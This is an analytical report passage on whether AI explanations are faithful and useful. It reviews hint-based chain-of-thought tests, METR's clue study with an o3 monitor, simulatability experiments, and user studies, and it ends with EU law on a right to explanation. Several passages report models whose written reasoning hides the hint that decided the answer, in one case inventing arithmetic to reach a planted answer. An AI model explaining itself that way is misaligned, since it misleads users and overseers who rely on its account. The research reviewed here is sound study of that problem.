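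Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran an early test of such explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their chains of thought defended the choice without mentioning the pattern. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a set of tasks. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that this result rules out the simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the chain of thought. The result does not show how much the written steps contributed alongside the pattern.

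Barez and colleagues report that even models trained specifically to write long chains of thought usually failed to acknowledge the hint when Anthropic tested two of them in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In one case the researchers added "the answer is 4" to a trigonometry problem. The chain of thought used invented arithmetic to reach 4, and an analysis of the network's internals indicated that the written steps had little effect on the answer.

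The scores are imprecise because, on a question with four options, an unsure model will sometimes switch to the hinted one by chance. An explanation that leaves out the hint is then correct, but the test counts it as a failure.

Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, found that models ordered to report hints did report them, but also reported hints that did not exist and became less accurate. Hints that appealed to the user's preferences were the most dangerous, because the models followed them most often and reported them least.

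The test may also be becoming less useful, because it needs a model that hints can sway, and developers try to remove that weakness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "vanishing signal problem" and quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledges that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning text was faithful.

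### Strict and relaxed standards

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. By their standard, the steps must be sound, meaning they follow the rules of good reasoning. They must also be causally relevant, so a step does not belong if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged. Finally, they must be complete, disclosing everything that mattered to the conclusion, though they need not include a line of text for every operation in the network.

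Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to be sound, which is odd under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness. If a network computes the third side of the triangle as 16 and the text reports 16, the text accurately reports a mistake, but Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful. Their evidence about completeness is stronger, because an unmentioned hint is a missing cause under almost any definition.

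Zaman and Srivastava (2026) dispute even that in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that an explanation can omit a hint without being unfaithful, because the test relies on the assumption that a network's computation can be cleanly described as a sequence of steps. This is a fair warning against treating the score as a general measure of faithfulness, but an explanation that omits the hint is still inadequate for someone who needed to know about it.

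*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than an account of how the model reached its answer. A model has no need to write about a hint it can use at once, but if it has to work the hint out, it will probably do so in the chain of thought, where people can read it. METR measured how well each model could get the answer from a hint without writing anything first. All three hints it reused from Anthropic were trivial by this measure.

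METR wrote 131 clues, some of them hard to work out, such as a note in a software log giving the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. To prevent lucky guesses, it used math problems with whole-number answers that the model had failed in all ten attempts. METR then judged the model's chain of thought by two standards. Strict faithfulness requires the model to acknowledge the clue, while relaxed faithfulness also allows it to show every major step of working the clue out instead. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that a dream suggested multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. Its chain of thought fails the strict standard but passes the relaxed one.

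Even on hard clues, the models were not reliably faithful by the strict standard, though they almost always were by the relaxed one. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written working, METR found three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard, and it suspects it may have mislabeled those three. METR and Barez and colleagues can both be right because they hold the same kind of text to different standards.

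METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the chains of thought without seeing the clues and judge whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3 percent of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 percent of those without. Both rates are high, but most flags would still be wrong if the behaviour were rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would catch about 10 and wrongly flag about 38 others.

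The detector did nearly as well on trivial clues, which is surprising given how seldom the texts mentioned them. It probably helped that the problems were mathematical. When a model gives a correct answer to a problem it cannot solve, the missing derivation is easy to notice. A loan decision doesn't need a derivation, so if an applicant's postcode tips a model towards refusal in a single pass, the model can still write a sensible chain of thought about the debt ratio and the late payment. METR's argument is strongest for behaviour that takes planning, such as sabotage, and weakest for the simple influences that matter in a discrimination case.

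METR's results also call for caution because the models usually ignored the clues, so METR had to use what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to get them to comply. The results come from 2025 models and may not hold for newer ones.

### Whether self-explanations help predict a model

Mayne and colleagues avoid planted hints altogether and use a form of the simulatability test. A model under study receives, say, a description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer. It then has to predict what the first model will answer for another real patient who differs in one or two features. The predictor does this once without the explanation and once with it, and the score is

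normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of 30 percent.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points when averaged over five predictors (a normalised gain of 11 to 37 percent). The results were similar when the predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users. Larger models did better within some families, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

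Someone who shares Sarkar's view could object that any sensible explanation would help, regardless of its source. Mayne and colleagues tested this by substituting explanations from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
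| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were more useful for prediction than an outsider's, and the differences are too consistent to put down to chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which contradicts Sarkar's claim that they have none. But the advantage is small. The outsider knew only the input and the answer, yet its explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the explanations' predictive value therefore comes from what Freiesleben and König would call justification, which helps because language models tend to answer as if they found similar reasons persuasive.

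Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2's answer was to continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, its answer was to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were much the same.

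Moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain, at 6 percent, compared with 43 percent for diagnosing diabetes. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This is some evidence that the explanations don't mainly cover up social bias. Part of the shortfall comes from inconsistency, since a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be fully predictable. For two models that the researchers sampled repeatedly, inconsistency limited the possible gain to 78 and 91 percent, but the actual gains were only about 35 percent.

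This is consistent with the hint test, because an explanation that names the debt ratio can help someone predict the model's answer for most similar applicants and still leave out the postcode that decided one case. Mayne and colleagues note that their score is an average, which may not give enough assurance where a single failure is serious. They also note that the models had no clear incentive to misreport in the settings tested. They tested only questions with two possible answers.

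### How people read these texts

The predictors in that experiment were language models. A person may take something different from the same explanation, and usually wants to know whether the answer is right rather than what the model would answer next. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, observe that there is no standard measure of whether a model's justifications help users tell correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers have so far devised their own measure for each experiment.

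Palod and colleagues gave 125 high-school graduates hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from DeepSeek-R1. Every participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw either the full chain of thought, a summary of it, another model's after-the-fact defence of the answer, or arguments both for and against the answer.

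| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Defence of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and defences make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments improve judgement. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so participants judged as well with it as with the two-sided version. The results for the defence of the answer fit the conclusion better, though it raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points. Each acceptance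 rate is based on about 100 judgements, so chance alone would typically move the difference between two groups by about 7 points.

The two-sided arguments are still the most promising idea here, and they resemble what Sarkar recommends. He thinks a chatbot asked for its reasons should say that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its answer. That would help a loan officer more than the refused applicant, who wants to know what the bank's model did and would learn only the arguments on each side.

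The layout of a chain of thought also affects how well people can check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats: a bare answer, a plain chain of thought, a chain chosen by majority vote among several, a plan followed by its execution, a series of subproblems, and a reusable template filled in for the case. They planted a single error, such as a wrong calculation, in some of the texts and asked 50 participants to find it.

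The plan format was the most popular, but people located only 57.1 percent of its planted errors, against 95.5 percent in the plain chain of thought. They also saw errors in 19.2 percent of the correct plans, compared with 7.7 percent of the correct plain chains. Lim and colleagues present this as a mismatch between what people prefer and what helps them. The gap in finding errors is large enough to take seriously, but the differences in preference and false alarms are not. The preference was 13 people against 11, and the false-alarm rates would correspond to five mistakes in 26 texts and two in 26.

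Readers can find a wrong calculation from the text alone. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) found that it is harder to understand how the model used the text. They studied chains of thought that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for easy arithmetic problems. They removed one sentence at a time, had the model rewrite a later sentence, and recorded whether the later sentence's meaning changed. Then they showed 80 people a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked them to identify the only earlier sentence whose removal had changed the later one's meaning.

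Participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48 percent. Degrees in science, experience with AI and time spent on the question made no significant difference. When at least half the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only about 40 percent of the time. Participants scored 38 percent on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21 percent on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

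The test is stricter than it sounds because it counts changes to the order or wording of the steps, which need not affect the answer. In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the sentence that mattered was a filler remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without the remark, the model began its next sentence differently. In another, removing a sentence led the model to start working out a quarter of 16 by multiplying by 0.25 instead of dividing by 4. Someone checking the arithmetic can ignore such changes, but a reader who believes that the text shows how the model got from one step to the next is usually mistaken about which sentences affected each step.

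Palod and colleagues measured this belief by asking participants, after each problem, to rate whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants found the chain of thought helpful 56.5 percent of the time, the lowest score of the four kinds of explanation. The one-sided defence scored highest, at 83 percent, even though DeepSeek V3 wrote the defences and a different model, DeepSeek-R1, had produced the answers.

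## How research papers word their explanations, and what readers come to believe

An explanation can name the right feature and still mislead the reader. Suppose SHAP gives the refused applicant's debt ratio the largest negative score. The bank could write, "Your debt ratio lowered the model's score more than anything else," or "The model considered your debt ratio and decided you were too great a risk." The second version suggests that the model weighed up the applicant's case, but SHAP doesn't measure whether it did. People who write about AI often use such phrases, including the researchers who develop explanation methods.

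### Mental verbs in research papers

Mind-attributing language is wording that attributes mental states or acts to a system. *Mindful Explanations* (Hindennach, Shi and colleagues, 2023) looked for it in 3,533 papers on explainable AI, from a collection that ran to April 2020. The researchers listed 30 terms for AI systems, such as "model", "algorithm" and "network", and kept the 12,893 sentences with one of these terms as the subject, because the verb then shows what the system is supposed to be doing.

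The researchers used a language model trained on scientific text to turn each occurrence of a term into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Searching for a fixed list of mental verbs would have missed some cases and wrongly included others, because "make" is physical in "make a salad" and mental in "make a guess". Another program grouped similar occurrences into 835 clusters. The researchers dropped the small clusters and those from a single paper or author, which left 205. They read 46 of these: the 10 largest, plus those that scored highest and lowest on two existing measures of mental vocabulary.

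They found 199 sentences with what they call metaphorical wording, such as "the model has learned to distinguish". Another 85 attributed agency to a model, usually by saying that it made a decision, and 73 attributed awareness to one, with verbs such as "considers" or "takes into account".

Together these make up 2.8 percent of the 12,893 sentences, but that isn't an estimate of how common the language is, because nobody read most of the clusters and the researchers chose some of the 46 for being rich in mental words. The study shows that researchers write this way, but it doesn't show that the practice is widespread, as its heading "Mind Attribution is Prevalent in XAI Research" claims.

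More than half of the sentences are also of the mildest kind. "Learn" and "predict" have settled technical meanings in the field, as Hindennach and colleagues acknowledge. Even some of the awareness sentences look harmless. One of their examples, "The model focuses on the vehicular ad-hoc part of the VBB application", probably means only that the model covers that part, just as a chapter might focus on the 1930s.

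### The polluted groundwater

Hindennach and colleagues then tested whether the stronger verbs affect readers. They had 199 people read a short story about a farming company whose potato fields are managed by an AI system. The system uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield, but the fertiliser pollutes the groundwater and many people fall ill.

One version of the story gave no further explanation of the system. Another used mental verbs, saying that the model "can make decisions" and adding "The model considers this" after the sentence about pollution. A neutral version said that the model takes in agricultural data, calculates which fertiliser maximises the yield, and produces an output influenced by the information about pollution. In the other two versions, taken from an earlier experiment by Stuart and Kneer, a robot called Jarvis either knew or did not know about the pollution.

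Participants rated from 1 to 7 how aware the system was of the potential outcome and how responsible it was. They next read that the experts who created the system knew about the side effects. They rated the experts' responsibility and then rated the system again.

The analysis treats each rating as a point on a hidden continuous scale, which six thresholds divide into the seven possible answers. It reports differences in units of that scale's standard deviation (SD).

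| What the estimate compares | Estimate (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| System's awareness: mental verbs against no explanation | 0.84 | 0.41 to 1.28 |
| System's awareness: neutral against no explanation | 0.23 | −0.20 to 0.67 |
| System's responsibility at first: mental verbs against no explanation | 0.18 | −0.38 to 0.72 |
| Change in system's responsibility after reading about the experts, no explanation | −0.43 | −0.87 to 0.02 |
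| Extra change in that rating with mental verbs | 0.46 | −0.17 to 1.08 |
| Extra difference in experts' responsibility with mental verbs | −0.54 | −1.21 to 0.11 |

Mental verbs clearly led readers to judge the system as more aware. If the hidden scale behind these judgments follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.84 SD means that a random reader of the version with mental verbs would judge the system more aware than a random reader of the version without an explanation about 72 percent of the time. The figure is about 56 percent for the neutral version and would be 50 percent if there were no effect.

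The effect on responsibility is much less certain. According to the abstract, people who read the mental verbs kept holding the system responsible after they learned about the experts, while the others lowered their ratings. The estimates point that way, since the others' ratings changed by −0.43 and the mental-verb group's change was 0.46 higher, leaving that group about where it started. But the intervals for both figures include zero, and so does the interval for the experts' lower responsibility. With roughly 40 people in each group, chance could have produced the whole pattern. The conclusion warns that such explanations might lead people to hold the AI system solely responsible, but in this experiment even the readers of the mental verbs rated the experts as more responsible than the system, by about 0.9 SD.

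A different problem with the finding about awareness is that the versions differ in content as well as wording. The sentence "The model considers this" tells participants that information about the pollution reached the model, which the unexplained version does not. Participants who then answered yes when asked whether the model was aware of the potential outcome may simply have understood that sentence.

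The neutral version is a better comparison because readers also learn from it that the information reached the model. Hindennach and colleagues compared each explanation with the unexplained story, not with the other explanation, but the gap between the two explanations is 0.61 SD, which is probably not due to chance, judging by the reported errors. However, only the neutral version includes the claim that the model calculates which fertiliser gives the highest yield, which gives readers a reason to think that harm to people played no part in the choice, and only the mental-verb version includes the claim that the model can make decisions. A cleaner test would keep every fact the same and replace a single verb, for instance by changing "The model considers groundwater pollution" to "Groundwater pollution is one of the model's inputs".

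The participants were online workers from English-speaking countries and volunteers recruited through the researchers' contacts and university, so the experiment doesn't directly show how policymakers would respond. Hindennach and colleagues suggest that the language of research papers may "trickle down" to teaching materials, the media and regulators, but add that no one has yet studied whether it does and how that changes people's view of AI.

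### "Algorithm" or "artificial intelligence"

An earlier paper, *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021), came closer to changing one word at a time, because its two experiments varied only the term for the system. (This is Markus Langer, not the psychologist who ran the photocopier experiment.) In the first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, among them "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". They rated how complex, controllable, familiar and human-like the system was, and whether it would do better or worse than a person at 13 tasks such as diagnosing illness.

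The second experiment, with 622 people, reused two stories about an employee called Chris from a study by Lee. In one, a system assigned him maintenance work in a factory, and in the other it evaluated his phone calls with customers. Lee had called the system an "algorithm". Langer and colleagues kept that term for some participants. For the others, they replaced it with one of five alternatives, including "artificial intelligence", or with "a manager".

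The term used for a system affected both how people perceived it, such as how complex it seemed, and how they evaluated it, such as how much they trusted it. The researchers had expected "artificial intelligence" to suggest something more complex and capable than plainer terms do. They also point out that participants in this kind of research often learn almost nothing else about the system, so they have to judge it mostly by the term. The term would presumably matter less to someone who had used the system for a year.

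Readers are sometimes right to react differently to different nouns, since a robot and a statistical model, for example, are different things. But "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" can both truthfully describe the same hiring software or the bank's loan network, so a writer can choose between them for effect.

The result also matters for experiments on explanations. If one team tells its participants that advice comes from "an AI" and another that it comes from "a statistical model", the two groups may have different levels of trust before they read any explanation. Langer and colleagues suggest that such differences in wording may account for some of the conflicting findings about people's reactions to automated decisions.

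### Suggestive names

Researchers also coin technical terms that already have an everyday meaning, which brings in the everyday connotations without arguing for them. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, call this suggestive definition. Their examples include "curiosity", "fear", "thought vectors" and a "consciousness prior", all names for techniques or parts of models.

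The phrase "reading comprehension" once named a grand challenge for AI, but by 2018 papers used it for accurate answers on particular datasets. Researchers examined one such dataset, made from news articles, and found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73 percent of the questions and that only 2 percent required several sentences. A model could therefore score well on it without doing much of what people ordinarily mean by reading comprehension.

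Lipton and Steinhardt would keep some of this language. They accept that a comparison with human thought, if properly qualified, can point to a useful source of ideas. But they object that a suggestive name is hard to replace, because later authors must either repeat it or confuse readers with a new one.

They argue from examples, some from their own papers, and say that they are not offering a balanced survey. But one example does show specialists mistaking a guess for an established fact. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a technique for training neural networks, attributed the technique's success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", but never specified how to measure that shift. Later work suggested that the explanation may be wrong. Meanwhile, another paper, also written by specialists, had described it as "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks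 hard to train.

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) define "glosslighting" as using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning, while remaining able to deny that meaning by pointing to the technical definition. Polysemy is when one word has several related senses. They call it strategic when someone benefits if readers pick the grander sense.

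"Chain of thought" is one of their main cases. Wei and colleagues, whose paper popularised the term, use it for a series of intermediate reasoning steps, written in ordinary language, that lead to the final output. They say they leave open whether the network is actually "reasoning", but their title states that chain-of-thought prompting "elicits reasoning" in large language models. The same vocabulary then appeared in the technical reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and at least one model family now has a setting with "thinking" in its name that makes the model write longer responses. Someone who reads only the titles and setting names would not learn that the first paper had left the question open.

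"Introspection" is a similar case. In one technical definition, a model introspects if it can correctly report a fact about itself that a stronger model cannot work out, even with access to the first model's training data. A slight advantage over the stronger model is enough to meet this definition, but most readers would expect the word to mean something closer to looking inward. LaCroix and colleagues quote a paper that applies "thought", "metacognition" and "deception" to language models, with a footnote stating that these words are not meant in the human sense.

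LaCroix and colleagues' analysis of glosslighting describes a real pattern, but it's a philosophical argument illustrated with terms and headlines, and it doesn't measure what readers came to believe. They say glosslighting doesn't require an intention to deceive, because a foreseeable effect on different audiences is enough. This makes the charge easier to bring and less serious. The name blends "glossary" with "gaslight", so it suggests deliberate manipulation, while the definition allows for innocent use. That mismatch is close to the fault the term describes. LaCroix and colleagues anticipate this objection by noting that philosophers and psychologists generally agree gaslighting need not be intentional either.

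Wording that plays down what a model does can also mislead. LaCroix and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting as simply getting the model to generate text before its final answer. A reader might infer from "simply" that this text has no effect on the answer, but it can help the model produce it. Calling the text "reasoning" or "intermediate text" doesn't settle the separate question of whether it accurately describes the model's computation.

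### The defence of mental verbs

Mental verbs are often the shortest way to say something true. Hindennach and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to make sense of a system's behaviour. Someone taking the physical stance predicts the behaviour from the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance predicts it from what the system is for and how it is supposed to function. Someone taking the intentional stance assumes that the system has beliefs and desires and will act rationally on them. The intentional stance can give good predictions even if it describes the inner workings poorly.

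Taken this way, "the model considers the debt ratio" means that a different debt ratio would have changed the output, which anyone with access to the model can test. A loan officer who reads it that way will make correct predictions about the next applicant. Such a statement can also be false. It would be false to say that the lender's model "considers" payslips, for example, because it approves everyone with a job without using payslip data.

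A mental verb is as good as the predictions it supports. The StarCraft players who attributed the AI helper's behaviour to fear were taking the intentional stance, and it gave them the wrong expectations. "The model knows that this applicant is a bad risk" is worse than "The model considers this applicant a bad risk", because it isn't clear what a reader should predict from "knows", and the word implies that the applicant really is a bad risk.

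Specialists may also read the verbs correctly without help. Hindennach and colleagues think the non-literal meaning is likely clear to people who write and read research papers, since they usually have a fuller technical description to refer to. LaCroix and colleagues quote Rehak's similar view that such terms are harmless among specialists but cause problems when they reach other fields and lose their context. This is plausible, but Hindennach and colleagues didn't test it, and they say it would be interesting to find out whether authors in the field see AI systems as aware.

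If the defence is right, papers for specialists can keep "learns" and "predicts", but a letter to a refused applicant should say what would have changed the result, because the applicant has no technical description to rely on.

### Claims about users that nobody tested

When a paper calls its method "explainable", it appears to claim that people can understand the method's explanations. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count how often researchers test that claim. The team, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, worked with a librarian and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or similar terms. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 percent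 of the original 18,254, reported some kind of study with people.

A news item from MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives the number as 126, which also rounds to 0.7 percent. This report uses the paper's figure of 128.

The percentage greatly underestimates the share of papers that include a user study. Suh and colleagues read 253 papers and counted the other 18,001 as having no human evaluation because their titles and abstracts didn't match a keyword search. They searched for words like "human" or "user" next to words like "test", "trial", "evaluation" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search could miss a paper whose abstract reported "a user study with 100 participants".

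Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search was wrong by a factor of ten, only 7 percent of papers would have tested their methods on people. Other counts suggest the error was larger. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11 percent of papers at three machine-learning conferences, and a review by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, found them in a fifth of the 300 papers it covered. These reviews covered different kinds of papers, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. It is much safer, though less startling, to conclude that a clear minority of papers include user studies, since all the counts support that.

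The paper also says that for every 1,000 papers that do not explicitly mention humans, fewer than eight provide empirical validation. This wording is loose, because the team found all 128 user studies among the papers that did mention humans and had not read the rest. The laboratory's news item turned it into a false claim that fewer than a dozen of "approximately 1,000 papers that never mention humans at all" provided any validation, when there was no such group of papers.

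Of the 128 papers with a human evaluation that Suh and colleagues read, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether the method was explainable, or compared the method with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. Many of the papers without a human evaluation implied that none was needed because their explanations were short or in plain language, and so supposedly clear.

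A user study would not have settled whether those explanations were faithful. A paper that claims only to report a model's computation more accurately needs deletion tests or planted answers, which researchers use to test faithfulness, and can reasonably omit a user study. The complaint about missing user studies applies to papers that promise understanding or appropriate trust.

Barez and colleagues made a comparable count for language models and found that about 25 percent of 1,000 papers on chain of thought treated it as a form of interpretability, which they argue it is not. The count is good evidence that the assumption is widespread among researchers, though some of these papers may make only a modest claim, such as that the written steps help a person check a calculation. Lipton and Steinhardt list "interpretability" among the words that have several meanings, so two papers that use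 it may be making different claims.

### A paper that changed its title

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, report three experiments on how AI advice affects people's decisions. They first posted the paper in April 2026 as "The Persuasion Paradox". In August they retitled it and drew noticeably different lessons from the same experiments.

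In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0 percent, 49.8 percent and 48.8 percent at the three stages, and their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. After the explanation, people were more confident but no more accurate, which was the original paradox. The rise in confidence was statistically significant but small, and some of it may have come from seeing the puzzle again, because nobody answered a third time without an explanation.

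The other two experiments, one using visual puzzles and the other using logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam, compared separate groups of 20 people. In both, the AI was right on six questions out of ten. Error recovery is the share of the questions the AI got wrong that the participant got right.

| Task and what people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when AI was right | Error recovery | Accuracy |
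|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The puzzle rows support the first title less strongly than they appear to. Readers of the language model's explanations corrected 13 of the AI's 80 errors, while people who saw probabilities corrected 30 of 80. The first version stated that the recovery rates "differed significantly", but it gave the same test statistic for this as for accuracy. The later version tests recovery separately across the four groups that had AI help and reports no significant difference, with p = .055, just above the usual .05 threshold.

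With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The group shown explanations also got its answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the group shown probabilities got them from a specialised puzzle network, so the two groups may not have faced the same errors. Low recovery doesn't by itself show over-reliance either, because people who worked without any AI solved only 24.6 percent of these puzzles, so many who rejected a wrong answer would have failed to find the right one.

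The first version concluded that explanations can make people rely more on AI without improving the joint performance of person and AI, and in some cases while "undermining" it. On the puzzles, the later version finds no significant difference in accuracy between any of the groups with AI help. On the LSAT questions, explanations by ChatGPT-5 raised accuracy by 24 points compared with showing only the AI's answer, and no other group in that experiment did better than the AI's own 60 percent. Fok and Weld would expect this result on a task where readers can check an argument step by step. The first version also reported the LSAT result, but someone who read only the title would have learned half of the findings.

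The two versions also present one proposal differently. The proposed rule uses the AI's answer whenever its top probability is far enough ahead of the second, and the person's answer otherwise. The researchers calculated that this rule would have been right 69.5 percent of the time on the puzzles. In the first version, they argued for it as the most accurate approach in the puzzle study. In the later one, they describe it as a benchmark derived from the probability group's answers, because no participants worked under it, and leave it out of the statistical comparisons.

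The revision may have missed an error. For the LSAT questions, it still reports identical test results for error recovery and accuracy (H = 22.30, effect size 0.254). Two different measures could agree to that many digits, but a copying mistake is more likely. The gap in accuracy is so large that it probably holds either way, but the claim that explanations significantly improved error recovery depends on whether the recovery result is correct. Anyone can check by rerunning the test on the participants' anonymised answers, which the researchers have published.

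## How claims about explanation reach law and policy

Cohen and colleagues posted a revised paper after changing their minds about an experiment. Laws are harder to revise, and several already require a bank to tell applicants why it refused them. An explanation that sounds right may satisfy an applicant even if it misreports how the bank's network reached the decision. Whether it also satisfies the law depends on whether the law requires explanations to be accurate, understandable or both.

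### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that affects them significantly, such as the refusal of a loan. A bank can still automate the decision if, for example, this is necessary for a contract, but the applicant can then contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. Article 15 also entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

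Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation. Its preamble mentions an explanation of the decision, but a preamble only helps courts interpret the binding articles. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) set out the two sides in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Goodman and Flaxman thought the GDPR did create such a right, while Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi found at most a right to be told how the system works in general.

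The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that the actual profiling had led to the opposite result. If so, the simple explanation CK received did not describe the assessment that led the operator to refuse her.

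The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the computation. A system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. If the Vienna court confirmed the discrepancy, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it reached the actual result.

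The GDPR requires explanations to be both accurate and clear. If a bank's neural network refused an applicant because of a postcode, the explanation "Your debt ratio counted most against you" would not comply, however sensible it sounded. A printout of the network's weights would be accurate, but it would not comply either, because the applicant could not understand it.

The judgment is less strict about completeness. The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The applicant with 36 points might then be told only, "You would have been approved with a debt ratio of 38 percent," and never learn that the late payment mattered too. But the CJEU also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the system used, so a single counterfactual may not be enough.

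The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check the explanation, since a company could otherwise supply false information. Its expert listed what she would need:

- the personal data the company had used
- the formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value
- the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers

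The CJEU did not adopt this list. It required the explanation to be true but did not guarantee the applicant a way to test it, although she can check that the underlying personal data are correct. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A regulator could also run the model on altered applications, which the applicant cannot do.

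These rules apply only if the decision counts as automated. A 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. So if a loan officer gives the network's score little weight, the rules may not cover the refusal. The rules may also change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. Those amendments were still under negotiation when another law firm, White & Case, published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

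### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

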